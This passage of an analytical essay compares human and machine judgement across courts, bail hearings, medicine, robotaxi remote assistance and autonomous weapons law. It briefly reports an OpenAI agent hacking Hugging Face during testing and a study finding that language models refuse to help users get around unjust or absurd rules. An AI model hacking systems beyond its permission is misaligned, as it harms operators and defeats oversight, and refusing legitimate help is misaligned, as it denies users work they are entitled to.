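| | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment | Polarity |
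|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The four commercial models made few errors, but those errors still tended toward rigidity. Gemini made only 12, so its tendency could be due to chance. The three models with downloadable parameters more often erred in the other direction, so formalism isn't a general property of language models.

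This rigidity doesn't seem to be fixed, either. Tu and colleagues added a system to Qwen3.8-27B that first establishes the facts and then supplies lessons about what courts did in similar earlier cases. The model's parameters stayed the same, but the number of cases in which it came closest to the court rose from 70 to 109. Without the lessons, its misses shifted back towards rigidity. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that GPT-4o's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. Tu and colleagues' results count against that. Posner later gave a more plausible explanation, which is that models learn from published opinions, and these contain the official reasons for decisions but leave out much of what moved the judges.

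The test has limits as evidence of judgement. It treats the court's decision as correct, though courts can be unjust. Recordings of these cases were already public, so a model may have seen some of the outcomes in training, even though the researchers changed the names. The researchers also selected the statutes and precedents, so the models didn't have to find what was relevant. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court, but its sentence still differed from the court's in 15% of the cases.

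### What developers leave to a model's judgement

The companies that build language models now ask them to use judgement. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions don't cover the situation. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation.

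| | What the developer fixes | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Safety boundaries, human oversight, and which instructions take priority in a conflict | What people want when their instructions are incomplete, and how to use context and memory |
| Anthropic's constitution | A few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons, and a very high priority for human oversight | How to weigh most other considerations in a given case |

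Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Model Spec, "consider context carefully", about how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. It may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it makes this assumption visible and lets them correct it. But it shouldn't slant its answers on a disputed question just because it infers that the person wants to hear a particular view. The model may therefore decide which facts about a person are relevant, within limits set by OpenAI.

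In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so these examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. In Hart's terms, they are clear cases, like cars in the park, and a model needs practice with harder ones, like roller skates and ambulances.

Both documents support premise 3, since their writers don't believe that rules can cover every situation. This gives the companies a reason to want models with good judgement, but it isn't evidence that the models have it, and the companies may rely on that judgement before it is good enough. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the revision followed the company's disclosure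 that one of its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

Models can also stick to rules that deserve an exception. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. Its criteria for test cases show how much judgement such exceptions take. A case doesn't qualify just because the user calls a rule "archaic", since the facts must count against the rule even without that kind of language. For example, a ban on exterior receivers isn't obsolete just because receivers have changed shape, as neighbours may dislike the look of receivers of any shape.

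## Human and machine judgement compared by results

Later events show whether a bearing was worn, a patient needed surgery or a firm went bankrupt, but they rarely show whether a court gave the right weight to a rule and to the case before it. Psychologists have long used checkable outcomes to compare people with formulas, and their results bear directly on premise 5, the claim that people can weigh the whole situation.

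In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, a trained person draws a conclusion from the facts. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formulas did at least as well as the people in all of them. William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 such studies. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that the clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of them. The rest were either ties or wins for the formulas.

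Meehl also gave the best-known example on the other side. Suppose a formula makes it very likely that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, but it would be silly to stick to its prediction. Premise 3 is about facts of this kind, like the ladder against the pipe. The example shows that people should sometimes overrule a formula, but not how often they have such a good reason when they do.

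### Why crude formulas beat experts

Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas don't even need good weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took data from earlier studies and converted each fact to a common scale, the number of standard deviations above or below average. They then gave the facts random weights, fixing only the direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome.

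| What was predicted, and by whom | People | Formula imitating those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
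| Later ratings by teachers, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights predicted better than the people in every row. The committee's 0.19 is probably too low, because it comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. If a committee turns away everyone it rates poorly, its ratings of the remaining students differ less and so predict less. The other three rows don't have this problem, because the people making the predictions had not selected anyone.

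Dawes attributed this to people being good at choosing which facts to look at but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

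One reason formulas can predict better than people is that people are inconsistent. Researchers can fit a formula to a person's own past predictions, without using the outcomes, and the formula usually predicts better than the person. It uses the person's weights but applies them the same way every time.

A simple rule can also outperform the average expert. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers chose the five financial ratios they wanted to see, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Only nine of the officers did better.

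These results count against premise 5 if it means that people are good at weighing facts. But the comparisons suited formulas in two ways. People and formulas usually worked from the same recorded facts, which excluded broken-leg cases by design. Simple weighted sums also suit facts that always point the same way, such as an applicant's grades. Dawes's findings don't show that equal weights would beat an operator when a fact can point either way depending on the situation, as a pump's full flow does when a main has burst.

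The formulas also depended on people to choose the facts and decide whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes wrote that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add. This supports the source claim, and it means people still contribute even where they predict badly.

### Extra information and better weighting

A person who beats a model may have facts the model lacks or weigh the same facts better. The difference matters because people can often give the model the missing facts, but find it harder to pass on how they weigh them.

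*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts use information beyond the recorded facts of a case. The test uses pairs of cases with identical recorded facts. Any program limited to those facts must treat both cases alike, so if an expert's decisions still tend to match the outcomes, the expert must be using other information.

Suppose a waterworks has records for 100 pairs of evenings. Within each pair, the model's data were identical, including the vibration and the cleaning record. The waterworks also recorded whether the operator stopped the pump each evening and whether the bearing turned out to be worn. The test swaps the operator's two decisions within each pair and counts the mistakes again. In 90 pairs, the number of mistakes stays the same because the operator made the same decision both times or the bearing was in the same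 state both times. In the other ten, the operator stopped the pump on only one evening, and the bearing was worn on only one evening. In nine of these ten pairs, the operator stopped the pump on the evening when the bearing was worn.

Without any extra information, each of the ten would be a coin toss. The chance of getting at least nine right would be

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1%

So the operator probably knew something that wasn't in the data, such as how the pump sounded. But the operator could still make more mistakes overall than the model, for example by stopping the pump on dozens of evenings when both bearings were in good condition.

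Alur and colleagues found this combination in physicians' real decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. They compared the physicians with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and liver disease.

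| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in need who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score did better than the physicians at several thresholds. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs and increased it in 42 of those. The physicians clearly had useful information that the score lacked. For instance, they could ask whether a patient took blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe and are not among the nine facts.

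The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to which rule is best. The last rule has by far the highest share but sends home 27% of the patients who needed care. Physicians who admit nearly everyone may reasonably have decided that a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. Treatment can also make a good decision look wrong. If a night in hospital prevented a crisis, the admission would count as a mistake under the researchers' definition.

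Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried to use the physicians' information in a later analysis of the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could make no further useful distinctions. Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions reduced the average error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. Using the physicians selectively looked more promising. One policy left the decision to them in a single group and automated the other 86% of decisions. The share of patients admitted fell from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who didn't need care, but also from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who did.

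Since about 42% of the patients needed care, this would avoid roughly 136 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients and send home about ten more people who should have stayed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to each outcome. The researchers picked this policy out of many after seeing how each performed on the same 724 patients, so it might do less well on new ones.

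A comparison can show whether a person or a program weighs facts better only if both have the same facts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares radiologists with eight algorithms, all working from the chest X-ray alone. Across 500 X-rays, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where every algorithm reported a collapse, the radiologists could identify some of the patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

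The published percentages imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so following that radiologist instead of the algorithms would have avoided only one mistake. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as extra evidence than as a replacement for the algorithms. The 

standard for a correct reading was also weak, because it was a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share the same habits. The algorithms came from a public competition several years ago, so the study doesn't show that people read X-rays better than today's models do.

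### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many organisations let a person overrule a program's recommendation, in the hope that the person will catch unusual but decisive facts that the program misses. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well this works in bail hearings in a large American city. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judge saw the recommendation and made the final decision. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

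A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend, even if the judge predicts well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

Some people in that lowest-risk 70% were in jail because the judge had detained them, which creates a selection problem, since nobody knows what they would have done if released. The court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar people, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that among low-risk defendants, a judge who releases 80% sees misconduct in 10% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it in 12%. Extending a line through these two points suggests a rate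 of about 14% if everyone in the group were released. The estimate depends on how the line is extended, but the researchers got similar results with several methods.

On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's would have. When they overruled the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

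The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference in their results seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To check this, the researchers built a formula to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, as did most of the people in Dawes's studies, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they added real information to the recorded facts.

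In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to salient events unrelated to the case. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, and their results did not improve. Experience didn't explain the difference between the groups, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

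Misconduct before trial is a narrow measure of a good bail decision. It leaves out how detention affects people who would have caused no trouble, and it counts both missed court dates and violent crimes as misconduct. The measure is easier to defend here because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at violent crime alone. The researchers couldn't rule out that some judges had other aims, but comparing defendants of similar race, age and charge didn't change the findings.

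Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, possibly because they made leniency less risky for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the election. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

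Studies in other fields have found similar results, with exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and another study showing that most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

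### People and AI together

The bail judges worked with one algorithm in one city. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so a *g* of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

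People working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When the people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment show both patterns, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

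| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. The people in the hotel task were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Giving people explanations or confidence levels for the AI's answers made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand, giving people and the AI the parts each did best. The average result of those three was positive, but they are too few to be sure.

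All of these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they mostly tested classifiers and came before the leading language models, so on their own they describe only older systems. The October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more work and includes generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53 over 1,955 results) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The pattern has therefore continued beyond the technology in which researchers first found it, although results still vary greatly between studies.

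Only 171 of the results in the update come from tests that included the AI on its own. The rest can show that a person does better with the AI, but not that the two together do better than the AI alone. A hospital that relies only on those results could conclude that doctors and AI make a good team when the AI would have done better without the doctors. The 171 results may also be unrepresentative, because researchers can test an AI system alone only on tasks it can complete alone. This would exclude tasks that require someone to examine a patient, where a person might add the most.

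In medicine, a model's advice can also help the person only slightly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with or without advice from a language model. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. The format of the advice had a large effect, so a hospital can't infer how much a model will help its physicians from the model's own accuracy.

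### When an override is worth making

A little arithmetic explains why the same person can improve a weak model and spoil a good one. Suppose a model chooses between "fault" and "no fault", and an operator overrules it *n* times. Each time the model was wrong, the override corrects a mistake. Each time the model was right, the override creates one. If *q* is the share of overrides where the model was wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by

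*nq* − *n*(1 − *q*) = *n*(2*q* − 1)

An operator who overrides the model 20 times adds four correct decisions if 12 of the overrides are right, and loses eight if only six are. Overrides therefore help only when more than half of them are right. That gets harder as the model improves, because it makes fewer mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the odds against a mistake are 9 to 1, so the operator needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. At 99%, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an uneasy feeling about a defendant usually doesn't.

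A simple count of mistakes gives an unnecessary stop the same weight as a missed failure. When the spare pump is away, even a fairly low chance of failure justifies a stop, so most stops may turn out to have been unnecessary. Counting these as mistakes would make the right policy look like poor judgement. A fair comparison by results therefore has to weight outcomes by how much they matter and judge many decisions together, since the result of a single evening may be largely luck.

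Outcomes can also depend on the prediction. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects some customers to tip badly, serves them with less care and gets small tips. An operator who stops a pump for the night may never find out whether it would have failed. The waterworks could learn more by having a mechanic open the pump after every override and after a random sample of evenings when the operator agreed with the model.

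A person is most likely to improve on a model's answer when they can learn a fact the model lacks, when that fact has a strong and known connection to the outcome, and when they otherwise leave the answer unchanged. If the model is more accurate and the person has only the same facts, adjusting its answer by intuition is likely to make the result worse. The person may still be useful for other reasons, such as being accountable for the decision.

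Premise 5 therefore has to be split into two claims: that people know more about a situation than the model does, and that this helps them make better decisions. The first is often true, as it was for the emergency physicians. The second is less reliable, since most of the bail judges made more mistakes because of their extra information, and only about one in ten did what premise 5 describes. The better judges' advantage seems to have come from facts such as drug use and mental health, so part of it might disappear if somebody recorded those facts and gave them to a model. These comparisons don't show how much would remain, because the bail algorithm and the bleeding score could use only a short list of recorded facts, whereas a language model could read the whole file.

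## Where people are kept to interpret the situation

Unlike the bail judges, who had a defendant in front of them and could ask questions, some people must judge a situation from much further away, using only what a machine's sensors send them. Driverless cars refer unclear scenes to remote assistants, and many governments want people to exercise judgement over weapons that select their own targets. Both arrangements resemble Erickson's proposal that machines gather cues and people interpret them.

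### How a driverless car gets help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks provide "additional human context" in situations such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's letter to the senator describes the process for its driverless taxis, which operate in six major US cities:

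1. The driving software comes across an ambiguous scene where more context might help. It may send a request even if it could confidently proceed without an answer.
2. The request goes to a free agent with training in that type of question. The tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The agent looks at what the car has sent and replies. The exchange takes seconds on average. The signal typically needs about 0.15 seconds each way for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines.
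4. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving, and it resolves most of its questions before an answer arrives.
5. If an answer does arrive in time, the software decides whether to use it. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Agents don't watch a car between requests, and they can't steer it. The closest thing to an exception is a Waymo tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company had never used it outside training. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, gives its assistants a slightly different role, letting them approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its usual limits, though the software can still reject or delay it.

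Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey asked how often vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what they do, but Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility gave no figures. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, which resolves most of them alone. Even if that is true, nobody outside the company can tell without these figures how much the driving depends on human interpretation. Markey's office (2026) criticised the industry's lack of transparency and its "patchwork of safety practices".

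### A stopped school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, the national road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do this properly. Waymo found a software fault that let cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The company issued a recall in December, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

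The problem continued in January, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

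The car's first response was right, and the human answer made the result worse. Officially, the software had the final decision, but it had sent the question because its own interpretation was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Its power to reject advice is more useful when a suggested path would hit a cyclist than when a person has misinterpreted the scene.

How much the software should trust an agent is itself a question of weighting. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and assumes that agents are right 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to

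(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

If the car assumed that agents were right 90% of the time, the chance would still be 31%. Waiting takes a few seconds and passing the bus could kill a child, so in that case the car should stay where it is and perhaps ask again.

Six vehicles passed the bus in total. The others were presumably driven by people, who misjudged the situation even though they could see the whole street.

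### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation before crossing, and the number of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive.

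Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes an agent 20 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. If 1,000 cars in a city without power each send a request every two minutes, 500 requests arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 290. After ten minutes, a new request would wait about 14 minutes, so the cars would block the streets even if the agents interpreted every scene perfectly.

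Most of these requests had the same cause. In response, Waymo was updating its whole fleet in January 2026 to give the software more context about regional power cuts. This moved part of the interpretation from people to the software, which was possible because the missing fact was easy to state and applied to every car.

A different problem, which may be harder to fix, is that an agent who handles one car at a time may never see which cars are blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could have meant moving particular cars first.

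### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders must apply the rule before they attack, and must include indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, such as a hospital losing its water after a strike on a pumping station.

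As a formula, the rule would forbid an attack when

*H* > *kA*

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the expected military advantage and *k* sets the point at which harm becomes excessive. But the law provides no common unit for *H* and *A*, and no value for *k*. A program could apply the formula only after someone had chosen them, which supports the source claim.

The quantities also depend on the situation. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage if enemy troops are about to cross it, but none the next day. The advantage of destroying one radar can depend on whether the strike is part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences. The radar case is an example of premise 3, because a fact about a different strike can change how much advantage this one brings.

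The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, believes such assessments require human judgement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. They typically compare sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a tank. The definition includes landmines, so autonomous weapons don't have to use AI.

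The ICRC argues that a general profile can't capture all the signs that a person is protected from attack. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to fire it. States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. The ICRC concludes that only people can reliably assess this kind of context.

That is convincing for weapons with fixed profiles, which have the same limitation as the small pump model. It is less convincing for learned models, which can weigh a gesture differently in different surroundings. But learned models face another of the ICRC's requirements, that users must be able to understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do. The ICRC calls using a weapon without this ability "tantamount to blind firing". A designer may therefore have to choose between a predictable profile that misses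 context and a learned model that catches more of it but is harder to predict. Better models would not necessarily defeat this argument for restraint, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at interpretation.

The ICRC's other main argument concerns time. When commanders activate the weapon, they have to judge whether every possible strike would be lawful, without knowing exactly what it will hit, where or when. A truck that is carrying soldiers now may be carrying fleeing families in three hours, and human judgement cannot make up for not knowing this. The ICRC therefore wants to ban weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in places without civilians. It also wants to limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of strikes they make. Like the micro-worlds of early AI, these limits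 simplify the situation until someone can work out beforehand what might matter.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines might comply with the law better than people in some settings. A system that protects a ship from incoming missiles has only seconds to react, and on the open sea there may be few civilian objects it could mistake for targets. A machine also doesn't fire out of fear or revenge, and it can wait for clearer evidence when a soldier might shoot first to stay alive.

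The ICRC partly accepts the premise of this reply, since it says such military objects are far easier to distinguish from civilian ones. It also points out that attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, which may include choosing a weapon that a person can stop. If an autonomous weapon proved to cause less harm, the same duty would seem to favour using it. But the proof would have to come from conditions like those of real combat, where enemies try to deceive sensors, and success against missiles at sea would be poor evidence of how a weapon would perform in a crowded city.

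### What states have agreed

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A December 2025 draft from its Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that this was one of two ideas that received particular attention in the 2025 talks. "Context-appropriate" allows the requirement to differ between a ship's defences and a city patrol, but someone still has to decide what each context requires.

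By September 2026, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment" instead. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended that "human" apply to both nouns. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that people would exercise the control. Türkiye said the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript from shortly before the report's adoption.

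Countries could therefore accept the same words while disagreeing about what a person must do. The draft's practical measures are easier to check. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to keep this level of detail.

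The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and the treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

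### When people accept the machine's suggestion

Keeping a person in the process helps little if that person approves whatever the machine suggests. This tendency, which researchers call automation bias, may partly explain why the judges in Albright's study followed lenient bail recommendations, though some may have wanted protection from blame. People can also trust a machine too little, as in the hotel review experiment, where the AI did better alone than with people's help.

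The share of proposals a person approves is a poor measure of automation bias, because approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly everything is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 950 good and 50 bad. A reviewer approves 98% of the good proposals they check, 20% of the bad ones they check, and all those they don't have time to check.

| Reviewer | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Overall approval rate |
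|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all of them | 931 | 10 | 94.1% |
| Checks one in four | 945 | 40 | 98.5% |
| Checks none | 950 | 50 | 100% |

The approval rates are similar, but the hurried reviewer lets through four times as many bad proposals as the careful one. To detect this, a company or an army would have to mix in proposals that it knows are bad and count how many the reviewer rejects. The test would also need to have the same time pressure and limited view as the real task.

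The Austin mistake was not automation bias, since the car had stopped and had not suggested that the signals were off. Automation bias is a greater risk where a person approves a manoeuvre or target that the system proposes. The ICRC's paper excludes software that only helps people make decisions from its definition of autonomous weapons, even if the software uses AI, because a person still chooses whether to attack. The definition would therefore exclude a system that suggests targets to an officer who approves all of them, though the officer would add almost nothing to the choice of targets.

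### Better interpretation and accountability

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability and about whether machines can make the assessments the law requires. These are separate reasons for keeping a person involved, and they call for different arrangements.

| | To improve interpretation | To have someone accountable |
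|---|---|---|
| What the person needs | Facts or skill the machine lacks, and time to use them | Authority over the system, and enough understanding to foresee what it may do |
| When they are needed | When the situation is unclear | When someone decides to use the system, and afterwards |
| What would make them unnecessary | Results that are as good without them | Another person or organisation that can properly answer for the result |

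Waymo keeps its assistants mainly to interpret situations. If its software came to recognise active school bus signals better than they do, it would no longer have that reason to ask them. Waymo would still have to answer to regulators for its cars, much as the waterworks has to answer for a log entry that a model wrote.

The ICRC wants people involved in attack decisions for both reasons. It argues that legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and that they can't leave it to a machine to decide whether the attack is lawful. This argument would apply even to a weapon that assessed civilian harm perfectly. But a commander who activates a weapon in the morning is accountable for a strike in the afternoon without being there to interpret the scene.

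Adding an officer who has five seconds to look at a sensor image and approve each strike would not necessarily solve either problem. The officer may have no more information than the weapon's sensors provide, and it would be unfair to blame them for a mistake they had no real chance of catching. A commander who limits the weapon in advance to attacking warships in a small area of sea for one hour has time to find out what else is there and can fairly be held responsible for the decision.
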